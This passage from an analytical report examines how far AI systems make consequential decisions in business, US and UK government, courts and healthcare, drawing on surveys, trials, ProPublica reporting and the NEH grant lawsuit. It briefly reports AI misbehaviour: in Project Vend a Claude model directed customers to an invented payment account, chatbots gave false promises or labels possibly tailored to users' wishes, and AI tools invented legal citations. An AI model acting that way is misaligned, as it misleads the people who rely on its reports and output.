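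The 77 percent is based on how a person and a model divide the work, so it doesn't show what share of business decisions Claude makes. An insurer might use a program to send Claude 10,000 letters and ask only for the claim number in each. That work is fully automated, but Claude decides nothing important. If the insurer instead asks Claude whether to pay each claim, and the program pays whenever Claude answers yes, the transcripts look just as automated, but Claude now decides which claims the insurer pays.

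A person can also contribute little to a decision despite a long exchange with Claude. A sales director might spend 15 rounds discussing with Claude which product to discontinue, then choose the one it recommended from the start. Anthropic would probably count this as augmentation, although the director may have contributed less to the decision than the insurer's engineer did to the claims. The engineer wrote the program and chose the question, the information Claude receives and what happens after each answer, and her choices apply to every letter.

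About 44 percent of the transcripts matched tasks from computing and mathematical jobs, and about 10 percent matched office and administrative work. One group, 1.9 percent of the transcripts, involved processing business and recruitment data, where a wrong answer could keep an applicant from getting a job. The published figures don't show whether a person read those answers before they were used.

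In chat, people seem to stay involved as the work becomes more valuable. According to the June 2026 edition of Anthropic's index, users took 1.53 times as many turns in conversations about the tasks of the best-paid third of occupations as in conversations about the tasks of the worst-paid third. Claude also wrote more per turn in conversations about the better-paid work, so its larger contribution didn't replace the user's.

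### Klarna's assistant and Claude's shop

In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's customer-service chats. Klarna estimated that this was equal to the work of 700 full-time staff. The assistant handled matters such as refunds, returns and disputes, while Klarna set the rules and let customers ask for a person.

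In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. It also kept using the assistant, although commentators often describe the change as Klarna abandoning its experiment. Later that year, the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff. Klarna could correct how it divided the work because people who knew how to answer customers were still easy to hire.

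In Project Vend, which Anthropic described in June 2025, a Claude model ran a very small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The model had instructions to make a profit, and it dealt with customers and made most of the planning decisions, including what to stock and what to charge. People from the testing company Andon Labs did the physical work.

The model, which Anthropic had authorized to set prices, lost money. It ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a while told customers to send payments to an account it had invented. Employees also talked it into discounts, which gave customers who argued well considerable influence over prices.

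In the project's second phase, described in December 2025, newer models with better tools mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to procedures, such as requiring the model to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The early losses are therefore poor evidence of what current models can do. The project is more interesting as a test of delegation, because even a model with broad authority did better when people restricted how it used that authority. Anthropic could close the shop at any time, and a failure would have cost it very little.

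### Who answers for a chatbot's promise

Outside an experiment, an agent's mistakes can harm people who never agreed to take part. The best-known ruling on who is liable is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. In November 2022, after his grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It said he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the site ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

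Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

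Air Canada had to pay Moffatt as though it had offered a late reduction, even though nobody at the company had decided to offer one and the chatbot had no right to change the fare rules. The ruling gives businesses a financial reason to limit what their agents can promise. A large company may still accept errors of a few hundred dollars each if its agents save more than the errors cost. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. It also received no information about how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, so the software may well have been simpler than today's agents.

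### What companies reported in late 2026

In more recent surveys, companies give agents considerably more authority. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), a survey of 1,754 senior leaders in business and government, reports that 41 percent of their organizations let agents make or approve "material business decisions". Agents may initiate financial transactions in 21 percent of the organizations and sign and execute contracts in 19 percent.

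A November 2026 PYMNTS study of large US companies found much less trust in agents. Although 89 percent used agents, only 20 percent would let them complete tasks, whether with approval or independently. Another 78 percent would limit them to reading company directories. The EY and PYMNTS studies used different samples and questions. EY did not define "material", so a leader might have had a $30 expense claim in mind. PYMNTS respondents may have been stating general policies that individual departments don't follow.

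The highest figures come from a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue, reported in Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026). More than half said their AI could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval. But the share was almost the same for five very different technologies, from 54 percent for tools that generate text or code to 59 percent for chatbots and virtual agents. One of the five, robotic process automation, is mostly software that repeats fixed steps. Respondents may therefore have been giving a general impression of AI rather than describing particular systems. A more informative finding is that 37 percent said AI had made it unclear who owns a decision.

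Only one available survey repeats the same question over time, and the trend it shows is hard to believe. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) covers organizations that deploy autonomous agents. The share that let agents make some changes to live systems after automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75 percent in July to 56 percent in August. Companies rarely change their policies that much in a month, so a different mix of respondents is a likelier explanation than a sudden loss of trust. Both figures also combine current practice with plans.

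In EY's survey, only 65 percent of organizations reported that they could immediately halt an agent or revoke its access, and 52 percent monitored most or all of their agents in real time. Nearly all had experienced at least one agent problem or near miss in the past year, but EY counted errors that someone blocked in time and did not measure how serious the incidents were. EY sells advice on controlling AI systems, so it benefits if companies worry about their controls.

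Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that non-technical employees, like the company's programmers, struggle to read everything their agents produce. This problem arose as the company used agents to close more sales per representative and process more contracts. In response, employees build tools to monitor the agents. An employee who reads such a tool's summary of 50 contracts relies on it to include any important clause.

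Pan and colleagues studied agents more closely than any of these surveys did, but their study ended in November 2025. They plan to audit deployed systems directly, which would give better evidence than another survey of executives.

In most of the deployments with detailed evidence, the business sets the goal and often the order of the steps, and the agent makes the remaining choices. People check much of the work and can usually stop the agent, though about a third of organizations in EY's survey did not report being able to stop one immediately. The agents' work can affect something as minor as a soft drink or as serious as a signed contract or a patient's treatment.

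## US federal reviews of contracts, grants and rules by language model

In 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group President Trump created inside his executive office, used language models to help choose which federal contracts and grants to cancel. A DOGE employee gave the model a text, and the model returned a label and a short explanation. People did everything else, so the models were not acting as agents. Outsiders know much more about these reviews than about most uses of AI in government because of leaked code and a lawsuit.

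### "Munchable" contracts

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and hires private companies for many of the services they need. In February 2025, President Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. ProPublica (2025) obtained the code the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) used to review VA contracts and interviewed its author, Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government. He started on March 17 and finished a first version the next day, using AI to write some of the code.

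The program gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. The model first had to extract details such as the contract's number and total value, then decide whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that VA could cancel. Its instructions were to spare direct patient care and to flag work that VA staff could do themselves, along with anything related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

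ProPublica also asked experts about the prompts, and they objected that the prompts left DEI and other important terms undefined and gave the model little information about how VA works. Judging whether VA could do a job itself would have required information about who worked there and what else they had to do, which the first pages of a contract don't contain.

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000 and the correct figures were in public databases. It flagged internet service for VA offices as too far removed from patient care. It also flagged a contract for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. The model had listed every detail of that contract as "not found" but treated it as administrative support.

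Part of the prompt corrected mistakes from earlier versions. All the corrections ProPublica found were for cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. Lavingia thought a DOGE colleague had probably told him the tool wasn't aggressive enough. So DOGE staff had a fairly clear idea of the result they wanted and adjusted the prompt to get closer to it.

### What VA did with the list

Lavingia says he gave VA employees the list with the "munchable" contracts at the top, and that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. He told ProPublica he would never recommend running his code and following its output. VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, called the review a "commonsense precedent" and said that contracting experts and senior staff checked each decision several times.

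Critics doubt that these checks were thorough. A document published by the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee argues that officials used AI to "make or inform" cancellations without meaningful input from VA's own experts. VA staff told ProPublica they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, they sometimes had only hours to defend a contract, and one email limited them to 255 characters. Reviewers with so little time and information would have had little real authority, but it is unclear whether VA reviewed Lavingia's list the same way.

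It is also unclear how much the list affected the cancellations. VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts, and ProPublica found at least two dozen of them on the list, including one for maintaining a gene sequencing device used in cancer research. But if VA had picked 600 of its 76,000 contracts at random, about 16 would have been on a list of 2,000 (author's arithmetic). This overlap is therefore weak evidence that officials followed the list.

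The true overlap could be much larger, because VA has not given outsiders a reliable list of cancelled contracts. Two senators said the list they received in May 2025 was "riddled with errors and inaccuracies", according to ProPublica. With a complete list, researchers could compare cancellation rates for flagged contracts and similar unflagged ones.

Lavingia blamed some of the flaws on the deadline, which he said made a manual review impossible. He could not have read all 76,000 contracts alone, but at an hour per contract, about 475 people could have read them in a month (author's arithmetic). VA had nearly 500,000 employees, though many couldn't judge a contract and those who could had other work. VA could still probably have had people read far more than the first few pages of the contracts it was most likely to cancel.

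### One question about 1,162 grants

The evidence is much better for the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholars, museums and archives. Scholarly associations and authors sued over its cancelled grants, and their lawyers questioned the people involved under oath. Judge Colleen McMahon describes the process in detail in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

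After Trump ordered agencies to stop funding DEI, NEH staff rated the agency's grants since January 2021 by how closely they related to DEI and two other disfavoured subjects. On March 12, 2025, the agency's leaders met two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, neither of whom had worked in government before 2025 or administered grants. Fox had already searched grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "equality" and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

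Fox then submitted the descriptions of 1,162 grants to ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", according to the American Council of Learned Societies (2026), one of the plaintiffs. He asked for a yes or no and an explanation in fewer than 120 characters. He did not define DEI and testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. McMahon found that Fox was looking for reasons to cancel grants that NEH staff had rated as unrelated to DEI. He didn't need ChatGPT for the grants that staff had already flagged, because he marked all of those as DEI himself.

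Fox and Cavanaugh did not read the applications. Cavanaugh testified that they relied on the short descriptions in a spreadsheet, which he considered thorough.

Some of ChatGPT's answers make little sense. It reported a connection to DEI in a history of how the plastics industry got cities to change their building codes, a project on digitizing books with movable flaps, and an anthology of stories about the Holocaust by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union. McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred what its users wanted to hear. The phrase "relate at all" could be a simpler explanation for many of the answers, since much work in the humanities has some connection to identity or inclusion. Submitting the same descriptions again with a definition of DEI and a narrower question could test this.

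### Who cancelled the grants

The law gave authority over NEH's grants to its chair, and Michael McDonald was the acting chair. DOGE pressed him to agree to the cancellations. On March 31, Fox wrote to him about "pressure from the top", but Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up.

The next day, McDonald asked DOGE to spare grants whose listed rationale showed no connection to DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation. Fox sent the termination notices under McDonald's name from an address outside the agency. McDonald had allowed DOGE to use his name, but he had not typed the signature and did not know that ChatGPT had produced the rationales.

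DOGE listed about 1,477 National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants to cancel and spared about 40. The cancelled grants were worth more than $100 million, about half of NEH's yearly budget, according to Fortune (2026). One went to Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor writing a book about a temple theft and the antiquities trade. She says NEH had required her to take a year's leave from her job to do the work.

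In Aghion and Tirole's model, real authority goes to the person who knows more. At NEH, two people from DOGE who knew very little about the grants overruled an agency head whose staff knew a lot about them. DOGE's real authority came from political backing, which their model doesn't cover well.

### "The Government's chosen instrument"

On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. In 2025, she had temporarily blocked the cancellations but had not found the plaintiffs likely to win on DOGE's authority. By 2026, she had evidence of who had chosen which grants to cancel.

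That evidence was hard to get. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned keyword searches or ChatGPT, and produced about 3,700 more after McMahon ordered a fuller search. The notices to grantees didn't mention ChatGPT either, so someone who lost a grant could not have known that a chatbot had labelled it. Without the lawsuit, a researcher looking only at the signatures might have concluded that NEH's chair made the decision.

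The government and McDonald both said that McDonald had made the final decision. McMahon found this impossible to reconcile with the emails. The government also argued that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. According to SDNY Blog, which quotes the ruling, the government's lawyers said Fox had used ChatGPT only to bring out context and "inform" the rationales. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that using it did not excuse the government.

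Her reply settles who is legally responsible, but not how much the model influenced the choice. An agency could follow a model's every recommendation and still be fully responsible, just as Air Canada was responsible for a promise no employee had decided to make.

Judge McMahon ordered the government to withdraw its termination letters but did not require it to pay the grants immediately, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*. NEH has begun to restore the grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. The legal reversal took just over a year, too long to help scholars whose research leave had already passed.

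### Regulations chosen and drafted by AI

The government has also planned to use language models to review regulations. In July 2025, the Washington Post reported on DOGE slides describing an AI tool to find rules that the law no longer required. The tool would examine about 200,000 federal regulations, and DOGE hoped to eliminate about half of them by January 2026.

According to the slides, the Department of Housing and Urban Development had already used the tool to complete "decisions" on 1,083 sections of its regulations in under two weeks. A department employee told the Post that the tool had misread the law several times. The department said the tool was not meant to replace its staff's judgement, and a White House spokesman said that nobody had approved a single plan.

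Such a "decision" does not by itself repeal a regulation. An agency generally has to publish a proposal, consider public comments and give reasons for its final choice, which opponents can challenge in court. The slides are therefore good evidence of DOGE's ambitions and some evidence that one department sorted its rules with AI, but they are not evidence that AI repealed 1,083 sections.

In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft new rules with Google's Gemini. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told staff that they didn't need a perfect rule and that "good enough" would do. A draft was supposed to take about 20 minutes. Some employees worried about errors in rules that keep aircraft and pipelines safe. Staff had reportedly used AI to draft one aviation rule, which was still unpublished at the time.

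A draft can still influence the final rule. For example, an official might ask Gemini to draft a rule on inspecting pipeline valves, and the draft might require an inspection every 24 months. If engineers then work out how often valves fail, they may change the interval to 12 months. But if they only correct the wording, the interval in the final rule comes from the model, even though officials requested and signed the rule. Measuring how often this happens would require comparing first drafts with published rules and asking officials where each number came from.

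### Did the models decide?

People chose the goal in all these cases, but they may not have chosen which contracts or grants to cancel. One way to tell is to ask whether the outcome would have changed if the model had given the opposite answer.

At NEH, ChatGPT's answer usually made little difference, because DOGE was very likely to cancel a grant anyway. The *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) states that DOGE marked more than 1,000 grants as DEI, then extended the cancellations to other Biden-era grants that didn't fit the new administration's priorities. McDonald testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate". If 1,000 of the roughly 1,500 grants had the DEI label, and all 40 spared grants were among the other 500, DOGE still cancelled 92 percent of the grants without the label (author's arithmetic).

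ChatGPT's rationales are better described as cover, since a written reason beside each grant made a mass cancellation look like a series of individual judgements. They were poor cover, because McDonald used the weakness of some rationales to argue for sparing grants, and the plaintiffs used them as evidence of discrimination. ChatGPT also didn't save DOGE much work, since one person spending five minutes on each could have written 1,162 rationales in about 97 hours (author's arithmetic).

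The VA model may have had more influence. VA cancelled less than 1 percent of its contracts, so the choice of which ones to consider mattered a great deal. If officials mostly looked at the top of Lavingia's list, the model's output determined the candidates, and a contract it had not flagged was fairly safe. If officials already knew which contracts they wanted to end, the list may have changed very little. The public evidence fits both possibilities.

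The NEH case is more worrying as an example of people taking power from other people than as an example of gradual loss of control, in which nobody ends up in charge. Experts and the agency's chair lost authority to two DOGE employees, not to ChatGPT. This is closer to Davidson's concern that AI could help a small group gain power.

The president and his appointees set the goal of these reviews. Models labelled contracts and grants, and officials could reject the labels. The labels made little difference to the outcome at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), and their effect at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is unknown. The NEH cancellations cost grantees more than $100 million before a court reversed them. The VA cancellations affected services for hospitals and medical research.

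## Civil services, ministries and courts

The Department of Government Efficiency's use of ChatGPT to justify cancelling grants was unusual. Civil servants more often use language models to summarize meetings or draft emails. The UK government has run large tests of these uses, and the results seem to contradict each other.

### Twenty-six minutes a day

The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports on a trial that gave Copilot to 20,000 staff in 12 public bodies from October to December 2024. In a survey near the end of the trial, 7,115 users chose a range for the time Copilot saved them on an average day, and their answers averaged 26 minutes.

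One of the 12 bodies, the Department for Business and Trade, evaluated its own 1,000 Copilot licences, and its findings seemed much less favourable. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) found no robust evidence that time savings were improving productivity. This doesn't show that Copilot had no such effect, since the department says productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation and it collected little data on it.

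The department measured time more carefully. For one week, staff kept a diary of each task they did with Copilot, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The department then counted the time as a loss if staff had not used Copilot's output, or had done the task only because they had Copilot. After this adjustment, the average saving on data analysis fell from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and generating images went from saving 1.5 hours to losing half an hour.

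The department also watched 11 people work, some with Copilot and some without. Those with Copilot summarized reports more accurately and took about 13 minutes, compared with 42 for those without. They were slower and less accurate at analysing data in Excel, although staff had reported in their diaries that they saved a lot of time on data analysis. Eleven people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the contrast is another reason to be careful with people's estimates of their own time savings.

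*An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026) surveyed staff with Copilot and a large comparison group without it, and adjusted for differences in their jobs and attitudes to AI.

| | Government Digital Service | Department for Business and Trade | Department for Work and Pensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 | 1,000 | 3,549 |
| People who supplied the main data | 7,115 users | 300 users | 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users |
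| How it estimated time savings | Users' guesses for an average day | Users' guesses for each task, less unused output and extra tasks | Comparison of users' and non-users' answers |
| Result | 26 minutes a day | From 1.3 hours saved to 0.6 hours lost per task | 19 minutes a day |

The 26-minute figure is probably too high as an average for all licence holders. Only 2 percent of survey respondents had never used Copilot, but about 20 percent of licence holders did not use it in a typical month. If that 20 percent saved nothing and the rest saved 26 minutes, the average would be about 21 minutes (author's arithmetic). The 19-minute figure may also be too high, because staff got licences by volunteering or through colleagues' nominations, and the department had no measurements from before the trial.

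Still, a saving of this size is believable. In Dillon and colleagues' randomized trial, access to Copilot saved about 17 minutes per working day on email alone. It is much less clear how the government benefited from the time saved. Some staff at the Department for Business and Trade said they spent it on policy work, and others on training or a lunchtime walk.

None of these trials measured whether Copilot influenced decisions. The diaries contain one hint that it did. In 51 percent of cases, staff spent less time checking emails written with Copilot than they would have without it. The emails may have needed less checking, or staff may have trusted them too readily.

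The government is introducing Copilot across the health service without waiting for better evidence. In June 2026, NHS England's *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools* announced Copilot for 505,000 staff, after a trial in which the estimated potential saving was 43 minutes per person per day. If the true figure were 19 minutes, the total saving would be about 200,000 hours lower every working day (author's arithmetic).

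Savings across the whole civil service look smaller. According to Head Topics' *Whitehall AI Survey Reveals Civil Servant Usage Amid Speechwriter Controversy*, 27 percent of officials who answered the 2025 Civil Service People Survey said AI saved them at least an hour a week, or 12 minutes a day. The share was 57 percent at the science and technology department. Head Topics also reports that Redbox, a language model tool that the Department for Business and Trade built itself, sped up research but slowed data analysis. The department's *Redbox@DBT trial* came out in September 2026 but covers a trial that ended in March 2025, so it describes a fairly old tool.

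### Sorting what the public wrote

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses. Officials or contractors normally read a sample, draw up a list of themes, and then record which themes appear in each response. With Consult, a tool from the government's Incubator for AI, AI draws up the list, and the policy team can change it before a language model applies it to every response.

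*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) tested the Consult tool on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six officials checked the themes Consult had assigned and left them unchanged for 60 percent of responses. Consult's F1 score was 0.76, where 1 is a perfect match. The score combines the share of correct themes the tool found with the share of its assigned themes that were correct.

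The incubator considers the order of the themes more important than exact counts, because policymakers mainly want to know which views are most common. The officials' corrections changed the order little, but on one question they changed which theme came first. Consult had put theme A first with 318 responses and theme B second with 277. After the corrections, B was first with 329 and A had 250, so an official who reported only the most common view from Consult's uncorrected results would have reported the wrong one. Makinson and colleagues describe the top three as unchanged, which is true of the set but not of the order.

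In a second, much larger evaluation, the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people checked 87,738 responses to a consultation on reforming health and disability benefits. In the main phase, the reviewer left Consult's themes unchanged for 73 percent of responses, and the F1 score was 0.816. When two reviewers checked the same responses in an earlier phase, their final themes were identical for 65 percent, and the F1 score was 0.710. The incubator concluded that reviewers agreed with Consult more than with each other.

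The design of the test nearly guarantees this result, so it is weak evidence that the tool is as good as a person. The reviewers saw Consult's themes and corrected them instead of starting from scratch. Suppose two reviewers each check the same ten responses and each change three, with no overlap. Even if every correction were right, Consult would match each reviewer on seven responses, while the reviewers would match each other on only four.

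The reviewers may also have accepted themes they would not have chosen. They took a median of 19 seconds per response, which is enough for a short answer but perhaps not enough to think of a theme that Consult had missed. In a fairer test, some reviewers would assign themes without seeing Consult's choices.

For responses from a campaign website, Consult scored only 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers who checked each response, and the reviewers scored 0.48 against each other. In a later phase with one reviewer per response, Consult scored about 0.86. The themes may have improved between the phases, or the later reviewers may have made fewer changes. The published scores don't show which.

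Consult probably has the most influence through the list of themes. In the Scottish test, officials marked 14 percent of responses as containing something the list did not cover. They later found that most of the missing themes had been in a longer list that Consult had shortened. A minister who reads only the final summary would not know that a view had been dropped at that stage. In the benefits consultation, the policy team worked from the longer list, and only 4.5 percent of responses had a missing theme.

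DSIT's *Consult*, a transparency record from the science and technology department, states that the tool "does not make any policy decisions". That is formally correct, since officials still sign off the themes and ministers decide the policy. But the Scottish reviewers hoped eventually to check only a share of the responses, once they had more confidence in the tool. Consult would then have more influence over what ministers learn about public opinion, without any new formal authority. By September 2026, according to the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, the government was still testing Consult on a small number of live consultations and planned a wider rollout in 2027.

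### Who can refuse a Medicare request

A US government programme uses AI closer to a decision about an individual. Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, traditionally pays for most treatments without approving them first. In January 2026 it began a pilot in six states called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The pilot covers a short list of treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and some knee surgery. Doctors can ask for approval in advance. Otherwise, the treatment is reviewed afterwards, before Medicare pays.

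Private technology companies carry out the reviews with the help of AI. The agency that runs Medicare requires a licensed clinician to make any decision to refuse a request for not meeting the coverage rules, which leaves room for software to approve straightforward requests. If the company refuses, the doctor can submit the request again with more evidence. If the doctor goes ahead without approval, one of Medicare's regular contractors denies the claim, and the doctor or patient can appeal.

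Requiring a human here makes sense because a wrong refusal can leave a patient without treatment, but the rule does not guarantee that the clinician studies the case. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the private insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 claims they refused over two months, using software that compared diagnoses with treatments. That would total about 100 hours (author's arithmetic). Cigna disputed ProPublica's account. If it is accurate, the software effectively decided nearly all the refusals that the doctors signed.

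WISeR also pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for the quality of their work. This gives them a reason to refuse too many requests, whether clinicians or software review them. The right to resubmit and appeal limits the harm, but less for patients whose doctors give up after the first refusal.

Medicare describes the companies' tools only as AI, including machine learning, which could mean a language model that reads medical records or a much simpler program that checks billing codes. The pilot is good evidence that a government will let AI take part in decisions about treatment, but not that language models make those decisions. Medicare could show how much the decisions depend on the software by publishing how long clinicians spend on each refusal, how often they overrule the software, and how many refusals are reversed on later review.

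### A minister named Diella

On September 11, 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that his new cabinet would include an AI system named Diella. He said it would gradually take over decisions about public tenders and make them free of corruption. News reports around the world called it the first AI minister.

Albania's information technology agency had already launched Diella in January 2025, with help from Microsoft, as an assistant on the government's website. It helped people find services and request official documents, which is the work it has been shown to do. When Rama made his announcement, the government did not explain how Diella would assess bids, who would check its choices or how it would resist manipulation.

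Diella also did not receive a minister's formal authority. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so he answers for whatever it does. Opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional. A week later, Diella appeared in a video speech to parliament with the face and voice of an Albanian actress, but the video is not evidence that the system can award contracts.

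By the end of 2025, there was no public evidence that Diella had decided a tender. That December, prosecutors investigating alleged tender rigging placed two officials under house arrest, the director and deputy director of the agency that built Diella. The accusations were unproven, but they point to a weakness in Rama's plan, which is that the people who run the system can influence what it does.

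Even a capable, impartial system would leave people many ways to rig a contract. An official who wants a particular dealer to supply 40 ambulances could require an engine that only this dealer sells. Diella could compare the bids perfectly and still choose the dealer the official wanted. To prevent this, Diella would also need some control over what the government buys and on what terms, which would transfer much more authority than Rama's announcement suggested.

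So far, Diella is better evidence of what a government is willing to announce than of what AI systems decide. The announcement still matters because Rama presented the removal of human judgement as an advantage, and citizens who distrust their officials may agree with him.

### Judges who signed AI errors

Courts provide clearer evidence, because they publish their rulings and the losing side has a reason to look for mistakes. In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. Julien Neals's ruling in New Jersey included invented quotations and misdescribed earlier cases. Henry Wingate's ruling in Mississippi named the wrong parties and quoted words that were not in the state law at issue.

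After Senator Chuck Grassley asked for an explanation, Judges Neals and Wingate confirmed in October that their staff had used AI. An intern in Neals's office had done legal research with ChatGPT, against the office's policy, and a law clerk in Wingate's office had used the search tool Perplexity to help draft the order. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

These explanations make the cases look more like failures to check AI output than like judges letting AI decide. Wingate, for instance, might have reached the same result without Perplexity. But a ruling also has to give reasons, and these rulings included some that AI had generated and no judge had checked.

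A Georgia divorce case shows how AI errors can reach a ruling even if nobody at the court uses AI. The trial judge signed an order that relied on two cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, as lawyers do for judges in many American courts. In June 2025, the state's Court of Appeals threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500. The appeals court suspected that AI had invented the cases.

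Invented cases are easy to detect because anyone can check whether a cited case exists. If a draft cited real cases but left out one side's best argument, the flaw would be much harder to notice and could do more to change the outcome. The known incidents of invented citations are therefore weak evidence of how often language models influence rulings.

In January 2023, Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, ruled that an insurer had to pay for an autistic child's treatment, and included his questions to ChatGPT in the ruling. Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in 2024. It found that Padilla had not let ChatGPT replace his judgement, because he had reached his decision before he consulted it. It also called for guidelines for other judges. Whether a judge decided before consulting a chatbot is a useful test, though in most cases only the judge would know.

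Courts have issued rules that allow AI but keep people responsible for the work. Interim guidance for the US federal courts, from July 2025, warns against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, and tells users to verify AI output. California requires courts that allow generative AI to adopt a policy on its use. Guidance for judges in England and Wales makes them personally responsible for anything issued in their name and advises against using AI chatbots for legal research.

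Such rules make it clear who is to blame, but they depend on judges and clerks having time to check. Wingate's new procedure is more concrete, requiring a second clerk to review each draft and staff to attach printed copies of the cases the draft cites. This should catch invented cases, but not poorly chosen real ones.

### What official inventories count

The US government's inventories of its AI systems are a better guide to how common consequential uses are than a few well-known cases. For 2024, federal agencies listed more than 2,100 uses and classed about 350 of them, or one in six, as affecting people's rights or safety.

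Most of these uses may not have involved language models. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that generative AI accounted for 282 of 1,110 AI uses at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 32 of 571 the year before. If generative tools were as likely as others to affect rights or safety, about 4 percent of all federal AI uses would be both generative and high-stakes (author's arithmetic). The true share may well be lower, since agencies often use generative AI for office work.

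In April 2025, the White House budget office replaced the old categories with one called "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. This definition is much closer to a test of who decides, but agencies classify their own systems. An agency could argue that a score is not a principal basis because an official signs each decision, even if the official almost never disagrees with the score.

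The inventories also leave out the intelligence agencies, and the Defense Department doesn't have to list its individual uses. An employee who spends an afternoon using ChatGPT on a spreadsheet may never report it, though the grant cancellations show that such a use can accompany major decisions. Each entry counts once, however many cases the system handles.

British records are less extensive. Departments are supposed to publish a record for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public, but a parliamentary committee found only 33 in January 2025. Neither country's records regularly include how often officials reject a system's recommendations, which would make them far more useful.

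In these cases, people set the goals and sign the decisions, while AI systems draft text, sort responses or help review requests. Officials, judges and clinicians can reject the output, and courts have withdrawn faulty rulings. There is little evidence on how often people overrule a system before a decision takes effect. The stakes range from the wording of an email to a patient's treatment or the outcome of a lawsuit.

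## Workers' unsanctioned use of chatbots

Unsanctioned use, which security companies call "shadow AI", is the use of AI tools at work without the employer's approval or knowledge. Government inventories and company surveys can count only the uses that somebody reports. An employee who opens a free chatbot in her browser leaves no contract or invoice, and a colleague who fills in the Census Bureau's form may sincerely answer that the business doesn't use AI.

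### Why people hide it

Some employers ban chatbots, as Samsung did in 2023 after finding that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to one, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper about finding unapproved agents on company computers. A ban gives employees who keep using chatbots a reason to hide it. In interviews for *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), some blind and low-vision software professionals admitted using AI secretly at companies that prohibited it. They had more to lose from a ban than most people, since AI can spare them a long series of keystrokes to find one chat message while others in a meeting wait. Supervisors know about some hidden use, though the people who keep records do not. Another interviewee, to whom colleagues sometimes report, had "turned a blind eye" when AI seemed to improve their work.

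Unclear rules probably affect many more people than bans do. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), only 6 percent of employees said their organization banned generative AI, while 34 percent said it had a policy to guide use, 41 percent said it had neither, and 19 percent didn't know. Of the employees who used AI, 56 percent had at some point done so without knowing whether it was allowed. Some may prefer not to ask in case they are told they can't use it.

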